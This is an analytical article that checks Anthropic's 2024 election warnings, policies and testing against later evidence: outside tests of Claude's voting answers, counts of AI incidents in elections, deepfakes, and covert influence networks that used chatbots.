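# Anthropic's 2024 election warnings and safeguards compared with what happened

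## What Anthropic said about elections in early 2024

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco, founded by former executives and researchers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat app and businesses build into their own software. On 16 February 2024, the company published a short post about that year's elections, describing how people might misuse Claude and what it was doing to prevent this. Anthropic named many risks, made a few promises and offered one prediction, and a comparison with later events has to treat these separately.

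### Elections and generative AI in 2024

Anthropic opened its post by saying that over half of the world's population would vote in 2024. The elections affected that many people, as the American broadcaster VOA reported, but only about a fifth of the world's population voted. Asplund, Bicu and colleagues (2025), in *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections*, counted a record 1.6 billion voters in 74 national elections across 62 countries. The post's other claims don't depend on its opening figure.

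Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request, had only recently reached the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google, Meta and smaller firms soon followed with their own chatbots (Simon and Altay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, 2025). Anthropic's December 2024 review, *Elections and AI in 2024*, described the year as the first major election cycle with widespread access to the technology.

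Misinformation is false information, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape public opinion, often through fake accounts. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A cheap fake is real footage that someone has made misleading without AI, by cutting it, slowing it down or labeling it falsely.

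Claude could do much less in early 2024 than it can today. Claude 2.1, the version then available, handled only text, according to Curiosity's *Claude 2.1*. The Claude 3 models of March 2024 could also take in images, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), but Anthropic wrote in December that Claude still produced only text. A user could therefore ask Claude for the script of a fake speech, but Claude could not generate the speaker's voice or face.

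In early 2024, Claude could not look anything up online. *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced that ability on 20 March 2025. Until then, Claude depended on its training data, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. If a state changed its registration deadline after that date, Claude would not have the new deadline and might confidently invent an answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

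### The post of 16 February

Anthropic wrote in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it had been working on election preparations since July 2023. It described rules for users, tests of the model, and a way to send people with voting questions to a better source.

Anthropic mentioned most of the risks in passing, as things it prohibited or tested for. Its Acceptable Use Policy, now called the Usage Policy, prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns. Automated systems checked for misinformation and influence operations. When Anthropic found a violation, it might issue a warning or, in extreme cases, a suspension after human review. The rules have since changed. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic bans deceptive campaigns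 but counts writing campaign content among legitimate requests, so it makes sense to judge its 2024 conduct by the stricter 2024 rules.

Anthropic's tests covered further risks. In policy vulnerability testing, outside experts questioned the model by hand. They looked for false or slanted answers about candidates, issues and the running of elections, and tried requests that broke the rules, such as asking for ways to suppress votes. Anthropic also ran automated evaluations, in which software puts large sets of test questions to the model and scores the answers. These measured whether Claude treated candidates evenly, how often it refused harmful requests, and how well it resisted producing disinformation or helping to profile voters (sorting them by personal data so that a campaign can send each group a different message).

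Testing for a misuse shows that a company thought it was possible and worth some money to prevent, but not how likely the company thought it was. Anthropic wrote about how its systems "might be used" and made no stronger claim about the likelihood of any of these misuses.

The post's most definite statement about risk, and the easiest to test, was about wrong answers on voting, which Anthropic described as a fault its model already had. It gave two reasons: its own research had shown that such systems still hallucinated, and it did not retrain Claude often enough to keep up with particular elections. Alex Sanderford, who led the company's trust and safety work, gave Fortune (2024) the same reasons later that month.

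Some of what worried people in February 2024 had already happened. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) mentions apparently AI-generated audio of President Biden that discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary. It also mentions a clip, from before Slovakia's September 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to talk about rigging the vote. Anthropic therefore deserves little credit for foresight where it named impersonation or false voting information in general terms. Its post did not mention deepfakes, which is consistent with its product being unable to make them.

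The promises are more concrete:

- Users in the United States who asked Claude for voting information would see a pop-up offering to take them to TurboVote, a resource run by the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Anthropic called this a trial and said it would arrive "over the next few weeks". Democracy Works (2024) confirmed the arrangement on 20 February.
- The company intended to use what it learned to offer something similar in other countries and regions. It gave no dates and named no countries.
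- It would have more to share about its automated evaluations "in the coming months".
- It would "communicate openly and frankly" about unanticipated uses of its systems as it found them.

Claude's app reached European users on 14 May, Euronews (2024) reported. In a note added on 28 May, Anthropic said that people in the European Union who asked about voting now got a pop-up linking to the European Parliament's elections site. The company also said it had clarified its definitions of lobbying and campaigning.

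The only forecast comes near the end, under the heading "We expect to be surprised". Anthropic expected 2024 to bring surprising uses of AI systems, "uses that were not anticipated by their own developers". This covers every developer's systems and uses of any kind or scale, harmless or harmful. With so many people trying a new technology in so many countries, it would have been odd if no such use had appeared. The forecast was therefore unlikely to be wrong, though it does give a reason for the promise to report.

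Anthropic gave no probabilities in the post. It did not estimate how many attempts at misuse there would be or how many voters they would reach, and it did not name any election as especially exposed. It also did not predict that AI would change an election result or claim that its safeguards would keep elections safe.

On the same day, Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference, along with nineteen other companies by the count in Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start*. In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the signatories declared that deceptive AI content "can deceive the public in ways that jeopardize the integrity of electoral processes". That is graver than anything in Anthropic's own post, though it still describes only a possibility. The signatories defined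 the content as audio, video and images, and acknowledged that cheap fakes could serve the same purposes. Anthropic's model wrote only text, so few of its outputs fell under the definition. The commitment to tell the public how it was dealing with such content did apply to Anthropic, and it overlaps with the post's promise of frankness.

### What Dario Amodei and the company said elsewhere

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken about elections at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. The most striking lines about elections in the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), came from other people. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked each witness what immediate threats they saw to the 2024 election, and Amodei named misinformation, deepfakes, and the use of AI to manipulate people or produce propaganda. He explained that Anthropic trained Claude on a set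 of written principles, including some against generating misinformation, but he cautioned, "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles". He also favoured a legal duty to label AI-generated material.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described giving a system everything a person had published, having it write a disinformation campaign tailored to that person, and doing the same for "a million people before lunch". Senator Josh Hawley extended the idea to the voter files of millions of people. Amodei replied that these were very important issues and returned to Claude's principles, which he again called imperfect. He did not endorse the scenario as a forecast or dispute it.

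In the same testimony, he spent his opening statement on biological weapons. He told the senators that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI could supply the missing steps for large-scale attacks. He classed misinformation among the risks "that we face right now" but gave no estimate of where it would lead.

Anthropic's next relevant statement, the 25 March 2024 post *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, mentions election integrity once, beside harmful discrimination and national security misuse, among the reasons outsiders should test AI models. Anthropic said it could already identify suitable outside tests only for national security. It also argued that tests a single private company designs and runs on itself are not enough, and the election tests it had described in February were largely of that kind.

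Amodei made the strongest of these statements in April 2024, in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. In the transcript, which a blog reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said Anthropic had tried to ban the use of its models for persuasion, campaigning, lobbying and electioneering. He and Klein were discussing an Anthropic experiment in which Claude wrote essays almost as persuasive as those by people the company had hired. Amodei said that perhaps "we already have to worry" about political campaigns and deceptive advertising. Klein then described an AI that knows a voter's search history and argues with that voter for as long as it takes, at a scale no human campaign could afford, and Amodei agreed completely.

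He added that Anthropic could forbid these uses but could not make every other company forbid them, and that an American law would not stop foreign actors with their own models. He found what language models "will be able to do in the future" quite scary with regard to foreign espionage and disinformation. This worry was stronger than anything in the February post, but he gave no date for it and did not tie it to the 2024 elections. Earlier in the conversation, he had estimated that AI models would start taking actions on people's behalf within three to 18 months, but he gave no such range for political persuasion. He had also said that the technology improves along a fairly predictable curve but that it is very hard to predict how society will adopt it, which is close to the idea behind "We expect to be surprised".

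### Stronger predictions from other people

Others were much less guarded. Simon and Altay, who argue that such fears were overblown, cite several examples: the phrase "tech-enabled Armageddon" (Scott, 2023), a warning that "elections get screwed up" (Verma and Zakrzewski, 2024), and the view, from a 2024 Aspen Digital event, that anybody who was not worried was not paying attention. Simon and Altay were sceptics before the year began and picked the quotations to show what they were arguing against, so these are probably more extreme than most views in the debate.

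Moderate opinion was uneasy too. The World Economic Forum's 2024 risk report listed misinformation, disinformation and harmful outcomes of AI among the dangers that might have a severe impact within two years. In a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern about AI's part in spreading falsehoods, and 79 percent did so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. These answers were not predictions, since a researcher could report extreme concern while thinking the harm unlikely in any given year.

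Anthropic did not forecast an AI-driven catastrophe in 2024. If none occurred, that counts against the people who did forecast one, but not against Anthropic. It also doesn't show that the company's safeguards worked, because there could be other reasons why no catastrophe occurred.

### Statements to check

1. **Claude could give wrong or outdated answers about voting.** Tests from 2024 that found such errors would confirm this. Consistently correct answers, without any redirection to another source, would count against it.
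2. **A voting-information pop-up would reach American users within weeks, and similar ones would follow elsewhere.** Evidence for this would be pop-ups that appeared before the vote in each place and came up when people asked ordinary voting questions. Late launches, or questions that failed to trigger them, would count against it.
3. **Anthropic would share more about its automated evaluations within months.** A publication with methods and scores would keep the promise. A general description without results would keep it only in part.
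4. **Anthropic would report openly on what it found.** Reports that included failures and specific cases of misuse would count in its favour. Misuse that outsiders uncovered and the company had known about but left out would count against it.
5. **People might use AI for misinformation, influence operations, voter profiling or posing as candidates.** Documented cases would show that the risk was real, but only cases involving Claude bear on Anthropic's own product. A lack of cases counts against the concern only where somebody was in a position to see them.
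6. **One company's ban would not bind others.** Campaigns or foreign operators who did with other models what Anthropic prohibited would confirm Amodei's point. If other developers had blocked the same uses just as firmly, the point would have mattered less in practice.
7. **2024 would bring uses of AI that developers had not anticipated.** A use that no developer had named beforehand in its rules or warnings would confirm the forecast. A year in which every recorded use was already on somebody's list would count against it.

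## Whether the safeguards did what they were meant to do

Anthropic published a good deal about how its rules, tests and voting pop-ups operated in 2024 and much less about how often they worked. Outside researchers mainly measured the accuracy of Claude's answers about voting, and the results were poor.

### Rules and enforcement

Anthropic widened its ban on political uses during the year. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, banned campaigning and lobbying only as business uses, so the ban did not cover a private individual who wanted help with a campaign leaflet. The rules against disinformation campaigns and against passing off Claude's text as a person's covered all users. If this version still applied in February 2024, Anthropic overstated its rule when it wrote that it didn't allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns.

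Anthropic revised its rules in May 2024, with effect from 6 June. The *Usage Policy* (2024) barred users from promoting a candidate, party, issue or position, asking for votes or donations, or lobbying officials. It also prohibited false information about candidates or voting procedures, attempts to discourage voting, fake personas, and interference with voting machines or the count. The clause on issues and positions is so broad that, read literally, it would stop a student from using Claude to write to the local paper in favour of a bus lane.

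Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company enforced its rules with a second version of Claude, which it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to compare users' prompts and Claude's replies with the policy in real time. Its assessment led to an automatic response or a human review. Staff also audited suspicious prompts by hand and retrained the checker when the rules changed. By October, according to Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), the company was also working with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services sell access to Claude, to catch misuse there.

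A checker like this can miss violations or flag innocent requests. Anthropic did not give the rate of either error in its 2024 election posts, which makes its main enforcement figure hard to interpret. In its December review, Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the past year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, bans. The number could be low because few people broke the rules or because the checker caught few of those who did. One user could also account for several actions.

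According to the same review, election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of all use of Claude, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the American election. These figures cover both the Claude app and the application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A separate figure, less than 1 percent of conversations, covers the app alone.

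None of these figures is a rate of misuse. Anthropic wrote only that "a small proportion" of election-related conversations broke its rules, mostly through campaigning, and that it had dealt with them. It didn't give the number of conversations, so nobody outside the company can compare violations with enforcement actions. If, for example, users had 100,000 election-related conversations during the year and 1 percent broke the rules, there would have been 1,000 violations, compared with roughly 100 enforcement actions. Claude may have refused most of the requests that broke the rules, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

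The app figures came from Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics so that Anthropic can see how people use Claude. Election-related use rose noticeably in the week of the American vote, 2 to 8 November. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, people asked Claude to explain or analyse political systems, policies, events or data. Others asked it to translate election information or write teaching material about democracy.

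This analysis is decent evidence about ordinary users but much weaker evidence about covert ones. Anthropic ran it on free and Pro app accounts in the United States, and somebody who wanted to produce thousands of political messages would more likely use the API. They might also ask for 50 complaints about petrol prices without mentioning an election.

### Anthropic's own tests

Policy vulnerability testing had three stages. First, Anthropic and outside experts, including Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chose a subject such as the mechanics of voting. The outside experts then wrote questions and tried each one several times, starting with what an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts, and moving on to deliberate attempts at misuse. They checked the replies for accuracy and bias and noted any refusals. Finally, they met Anthropic's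 staff to decide what needed fixing.

The first tests on voting procedures found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registration and voting requirements. Anthropic drew up about ten remedies, such as having Claude give longer answers to sensitive questions and avoid offering personal opinions on controversial ones. By December, the company had completed more than a dozen rounds of testing, including rounds before the elections in India, South Africa and Mexico. During the American election period, it tested daily how Claude responded to misinformation. But it did not publish how many answers were wrong before and after the fixes.

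Experts are slow and expensive, so Anthropic also gave a language model some of their questions and had it write hundreds more in the same style. One set contained over 700 questions about running elections in the European Union. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 57 of them (89 percent) to be generally relevant. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 95 percent.

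Anthropic acknowledged that the irrelevant questions added noise and argued that the large number of questions compensated for it. A large number helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help if the faulty questions share a bias, such as being easier than the ones voters ask. Relevance is also a weak test of a question's quality, because the answer on file for a relevant question can still be wrong.

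One of the two improvements Anthropic reported from these tests was a 47.2 percent improvement in how well Claude mentioned its knowledge cutoff when a question called for it. The company had added the cutoff, then August 2023, to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It compared the older Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus without the system prompt, and Claude 3 Opus with it. Comparing the two Opus versions would isolate the effect of the prompt, but Anthropic doesn't specify in its text which two versions produced the 47.2 percent figure.

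The wording also leaves unclear whether the share of answers mentioning the cutoff rose by 47.2 percentage points or by 47.2 percent. If the share had been 20 percent before, it would have risen to about 67 percent in the first case and about 29 percent in the second.

The second result was a 10.4 percent improvement in how often Claude referred people to authoritative sources. Anthropic credited the gain to fine-tuning that rewarded the model for these referrals. However, it compared Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, a model from a later generation that surely differed in many other ways. Any of those differences might have made it more likely to recommend an official website.

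Neither figure measures accuracy. Suppose Claude had told a voter that registration closed 20 days before the election, added that its information dated from August 2023, and recommended checking with the county. That answer would pass both measures even if the real deadline was 10 days before the election. Anthropic also measured accuracy on EU election questions, but its written account gives no figure for any improvement. The warnings were still useful, since a voter who followed the advice would find the right date, but they did not make Claude's answers more reliable.

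### Voting information in 2024

The pop-up in the Claude app was meant to make up for this weakness. The American version was running by 6 June, five months before the vote. Anthropic had announced the European one by 28 May, nine days before voting began for the European Parliament. By December, it had also directed people to the Electoral Commission in the United Kingdom and to the French government's elections site. It did not say when these pop-ups launched, so it is unclear how much of either campaign they covered before the two countries voted in early July.

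Anthropic did not report how many voting questions triggered a pop-up or how many people followed its link. Users could ignore the pop-up and read Claude's answer.

France's snap parliamentary election showed how quickly that answer could become outdated. President Macron called it on 9 June, with voting on 30 June and 7 July. The training data of Anthropic's model ended in April, so the model had no information about the vote. Anthropic responded with clearer notices about the cutoff in the system prompt and the pop-up. It had published its 47.2 percent improvement in this same behaviour only three days before Macron's announcement, so that fix had evidently not been enough. To illustrate the new fix, the company compared an answer from Claude Opus with one from a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with the 10.4 percent, the change of model may explain part of the difference.

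Two outside groups tested Claude's answers in 2024. The AI Democracy Projects, run by the newsroom Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, did so in January, before the pop-up existed. More than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists, working in small teams, put 26 questions to five models and voted on the replies. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, reported that team majorities judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate. The share was about one in five for OpenAI's GPT-4 and more than 60 percent for each of the models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

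Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Nevada lets people register on election day, but Claude and three other models gave a deadline weeks earlier. The state's chief election official, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the test and said that anyone relying on such an answer near election day "would have never voted". When asked whether there was voter fraud in Georgia, Claude said it had no definitive evidence either way, although official reviews had upheld the 2020 result. Angwin and colleagues also found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones, which raises doubts about Anthropic's decision to lengthen some of Claude's answers.

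The test had only 26 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by almost four percentage points. The raters also knew which company's model they were judging. Proof News wrote in *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* that it was unsure whether the differences among the four weaker models would remain in a more robust sample. The finding that Claude often got voting questions wrong is more reliable, especially because Anthropic had said much the same.

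Anthropic did not dispute the method. It pointed to the coming TurboVote pop-up, but a spokesperson, Sally Aldous, told Proof News that the pop-up would not initially reach the API, which the testers had used. The API results therefore don't show what users of Anthropic's own app would have seen later in the year, once the pop-up was in place. They are relevant to voters who used Claude through another company's website or app, often without knowing it, and would have had no pop-up.

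The second group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, tested five models on 18 July, also through their APIs. The test, reported in *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024), used 77 questions about voting with a disability, including some written as if by bad actors. On the other questions, 40 percent of the answers from Claude 3 Opus contained incorrect information, compared with 35 percent for ChatGPT-4 and 26 percent for Google's Gemini.

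The researchers counted even minor slips, such as a broken link, but some of Claude's errors were serious. It named Tennessee and Utah as states with curbside voting, in which a voter casts a ballot outside the polling place, often from a car, but neither state permits it. It also told users that curbside voting was legal in Alabama, which had outlawed it in 2021. A voter who believed this might reach the polling place on election day and be unable to vote.

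Gemini made fewer errors partly because it avoided a substantive answer 49 percent of the time. Google had restricted the model's election answers, and the restriction, though inconsistent, also applied in the API. Anthropic had put its main safeguard in the app, which left out people who used Claude another way.

Anthropic's 10.4 percent result measured how often Claude referred people to a source, but not whether the referral was correct. When the researchers in this test asked five models for authoritative sources, 45 percent of the answers contained errors, and Claude was among the models that gave wrong page names or links. The models handled deliberate misuse better. All of them refused to help undermine a candidate who stood to gain from accessible polling places, although some complied with other harmful requests.

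Claude's error rate was slightly lower in July than in January, but this is not good evidence of improvement. Linzer and colleagues asked different questions, in an area where the law varies greatly between states, and used a different scoring method.

### The same safeguard in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, Claude could search the web, so its knowledge cutoff alone could no longer explain outdated answers. In April that year, Anthropic reported test results for two of its current models. Opus 4.7 started a web search for 92 percent of questions about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that the app consistently directed users to up-to-date information. The app still had the TurboVote pop-up, now called a banner, and the company planned a similar one for Brazil.

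Anthropic also tested the models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet to 99.8 percent, or all but one. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, appropriate responses fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet. These figures are more informative than those the company gave in 2024, but they do not measure the accuracy of Claude's answers about voting.

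Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news and described the test in *Introducing NewsBench*. Claude had the best average score for the quality of its sources, but Forum AI found at least one factual error in 41 percent of Claude's answers, compared with about 9 percent of ChatGPT's. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered the test in May.

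An October study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting in 63 close races, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, which Bot Mutiny described in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

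McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny. In the app, a banner may appear beside a wrong answer about voting, but it does not correct the answer.

OpenAI also worked with Democracy Works, but it draws voting and registration information from the organisation's API, according to Bernard (2026) in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Anthropic's banner instead sends users to the organisation's website. Correct data in the answer itself would help people who never click a link. This may be one reason ChatGPT made fewer errors, though no one has tested that explanation.

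### The remaining promises

In February 2024, Anthropic promised to share more about its automated evaluations "in the coming months". In June, it explained its method and released some of the test sets for others to use. This kept the promise, but only minimally. Anthropic said its tests included even treatment of candidates and refusal of harmful requests, but its written account gives no scores for either.

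It is harder to say that Anthropic kept its promise to communicate "openly and frankly" about unanticipated uses. In the December review, the company volunteered the French problem and the number of enforcement actions, but it did not describe any case of misuse or identify any use that had surprised it. It later published an account of an influence network that had used Claude.

Little in the Munich accord applied to a company whose model produced only text. Anthropic met the commitment to inform the public with its posts in June, October and December. Amazon and Google had also signed, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic to roll out new features for combating election misinformation* (2024). Anthropic's work with them also fits the accord's purpose, but the company did not report whether that work uncovered any misuse.

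## What observers recorded of AI in the 2024 elections

Researchers found AI-made content in most of the countries that held national elections in 2024, but it was a small share of the misinformation that platforms and fact-checkers recorded. The best-known cases were fake voices, images and videos, which Claude could not make. The best-documented cases of covert political text were generated with ChatGPT.

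### Counting incidents

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, made the widest count. Its paper *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers the 50 countries that held competitive national elections and records 215 incidents. Forty of the countries had at least one incident, with an average of between five and six each. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, but 46 percent had no known source. The foreign share could therefore have been between 20 and 66 percent.

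The panel classed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful. However, its researchers worked from media reports, and its press release described these incidents as "portrayed as having a harmful role" (IPIE, 2025). Journalists are more likely to write about a shocking fake than about a campaign that used AI to edit a leaflet, so harmful uses were probably a smaller share of all uses.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, classified cases by intent. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in the magazine WIRED's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. These 39 included parodies, campaign material and chatbots that gave wrong answers to genuine questions. Some were still harmful, because a wrong answer about a deadline can keep somebody from voting. That may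 be one reason their share of deceptive cases is lower than IPIE's share of harmful ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they had a position to defend. But they used someone else's list of cases, which limited their ability to pick ones that supported their view. The list had faults, including a supposed deepfake that turned out to show a hired actor.

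The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only viral cases. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports 16 during the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The institute found far more AI disinformation in the American election than in the year's earlier votes but still called the amount relatively moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the research. Without an American total, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the size of the country and the length of its campaign.

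The results depend heavily on how a case is defined. Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) reported that, as of May 2024, the Turing Institute had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17 percent. IPIE's figure was 80 percent of countries, but it included candidates' own use of AI, whereas the Turing Institute looked for interference. Some of the 112 elections had also not yet taken place.

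Counts from news reports also miss whatever journalists don't learn about. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found 14 AI cases in 482 articles about the two French campaigns. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* warns that political actors often have little incentive to reveal their use of AI. Coverage is also uneven between countries. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, started its own tracker in April because many newsrooms would concentrate on the American, British and EU votes, GIJN (2024) reported.

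Press attention can also inflate a count of incidents. The Abundance Institute, an American think tank, collected about 46,000 articles and looked for incidents by finding similar headlines on several websites. In *Part V*, the institute listed 19 incidents and judged that nearly half did not involve generative AI. One of those was Donald Trump's false claim that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. The institute also put what it called an "AI-generated image" of Taylor Swift in this group, so its sorting wasn't entirely reliable.

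### Common across countries, rare among falsehoods

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation (Clegg, 2024, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*). This seems to conflict with IPIE's figure. Meta's figure covers the election periods in the United States, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Mexico, Brazil, South Africa, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

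Both figures can be correct because IPIE counted countries and Meta counted pieces of misinformation. Suppose 50 countries hold elections and fact-checkers identify 1,000 false posts in each, or 50,000 in total. If five of the posts in each of 40 countries are AI-made, that is 200 posts, or 0.4 percent of the total, but 80 percent of the countries have had at least one. The share of countries would be the same if each of the 40 had only one AI-made post.

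The example also leaves out audience size. A post with ten million views counts the same as one with ten, so neither percentage measures how much AI-made material voters saw.

Meta's figure may understate AI's share of political misinformation, because the company compared political and social AI content with all fact-checked misinformation, which could include false health cures or celebrity rumours. Fact-checkers also examine only some posts, and they may judge a written claim false without finding out whether a person or a model wrote it. Meta had an interest in presenting its platforms as safe, and outsiders can't recalculate the percentage from the numbers it published.

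Private messages are a particularly important gap in these records. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) argues that people are worse at spotting fakes when they receive them alone, by phone or direct message, than when they see them in public, where others can point out errors. Databases may therefore be especially prone to missing the fakes most likely to convince someone.

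Cheap fakes were more common than deepfakes wherever researchers compared them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, whose collection of misinformation about the American election contained seven times as many uses of cheap fakes as of AI-made content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than twenty to one. AI accounted for one in eight of the two kinds combined in the American collection. This is well above Meta's 1 percent, but it leaves out false statements that people only typed or said.

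Some cheap fakes took little work. Somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. An actor posed as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, and accused him of misconduct in a video that received millions of views, according to the Abundance Institute. By April, Microsoft had found that fake news stories with a real outlet's logo attracted several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video it had assessed.

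Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the 39 deceptive cases, people could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. This is good evidence that AI wasn't essential to those fakes. It is less relevant to the fear Amodei had discussed with Ezra Klein, of an AI that argues separately with each of millions of voters. Making a thousand different messages by hand at 200 dollars each would cost 200,000 dollars, and AI would matter most by lowering the cost of each message.

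### Fake voices and false endorsements

The robocall that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's primary combined two risks that Anthropic named, impersonating a candidate and discouraging people from voting. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that it reached up to 25,000 voters. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the person responsible $6 million. Every recipient heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out. Nobody has established how many people believed the call or stayed at home because of it.

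On 13 January, the day of Taiwan's presidential election, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese Communist Party posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* describes the voice as likely AI-generated and says YouTube acted before many users saw the videos. The same group circulated AI-made memes accusing the eventual winner, William Lai, of embezzlement, and several campaigns used AI-generated newsreaders. This was the first time Microsoft had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

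A fake letter with the same endorsement had appeared online a few days before the Gou audio, so AI added a voice to a deception already under way. Both this case and the robocall came before Anthropic's February post, so neither counts as something Anthropic predicted.

Similar fakes appeared later in the year. The Turing Institute's research on the US election found that smears were the most common type, according to Gilbert + Tobin. One was a parody in which a fake Harris made discriminatory comments, and Elon Musk reposted it without the original label. Stockwell writes in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that Russian-linked Facebook pages used xenophobic AI images in Britain, and that British users made deepfakes to mock politicians.

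Some of the clearest harm was to the people in the images, and election results do not measure it. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them, and warns that more such cases could discourage women from standing. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) found that in Brazil and Mexico, demeaning and non-consensual AI content disproportionately targeted female and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Anthropic's February post did not discuss this danger.

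### Covert networks with chatbots

Influence operations are the risk on Anthropic's list that is closest to its own product, because somebody who runs hundreds of fake accounts needs a steady supply of text. OpenAI published the most detailed evidence. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) says that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hackers as well as propagandists. Four of the networks had produced at least some election content:

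- Iranian operators generated comments and long articles about the American election, along with material on Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence.
- Accounts in Rwanda wrote comments about that country's election, which other accounts then posted on X. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) credits researchers at Clemson University with the first lead.
- An Israeli company, which OpenAI called Zero Zeno, wrote comments on the Indian election for less than a day before OpenAI stopped it.
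- A network called A2Z mainly wrote about Azerbaijan but also commented on the European Parliament election in France and on politics in several other countries.

OpenAI put all four operations in the second-lowest of six categories for how far an operation has spread. Most of the posts it identified received few or no likes, shares or comments. Among the case studies in the same report, the deception that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about AI.

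In Ghana's December election, DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, ran a supposed youth initiative named Empowering Ghana that supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia. According to OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to write articles, social media posts and batches of about 30 admiring comments. A single account would post each batch under one of the initiative's own posts. The Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but 54 percent of them also followed the same page about Australian legislation, which suggests that many were fake. The initiative had 1,535 followers on X, where the numbers looked more natural.

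OpenAI banned the operators before the election, but the website and social media accounts kept publishing until the day after it. The operators may have saved up material, written new material themselves or used another company's model.

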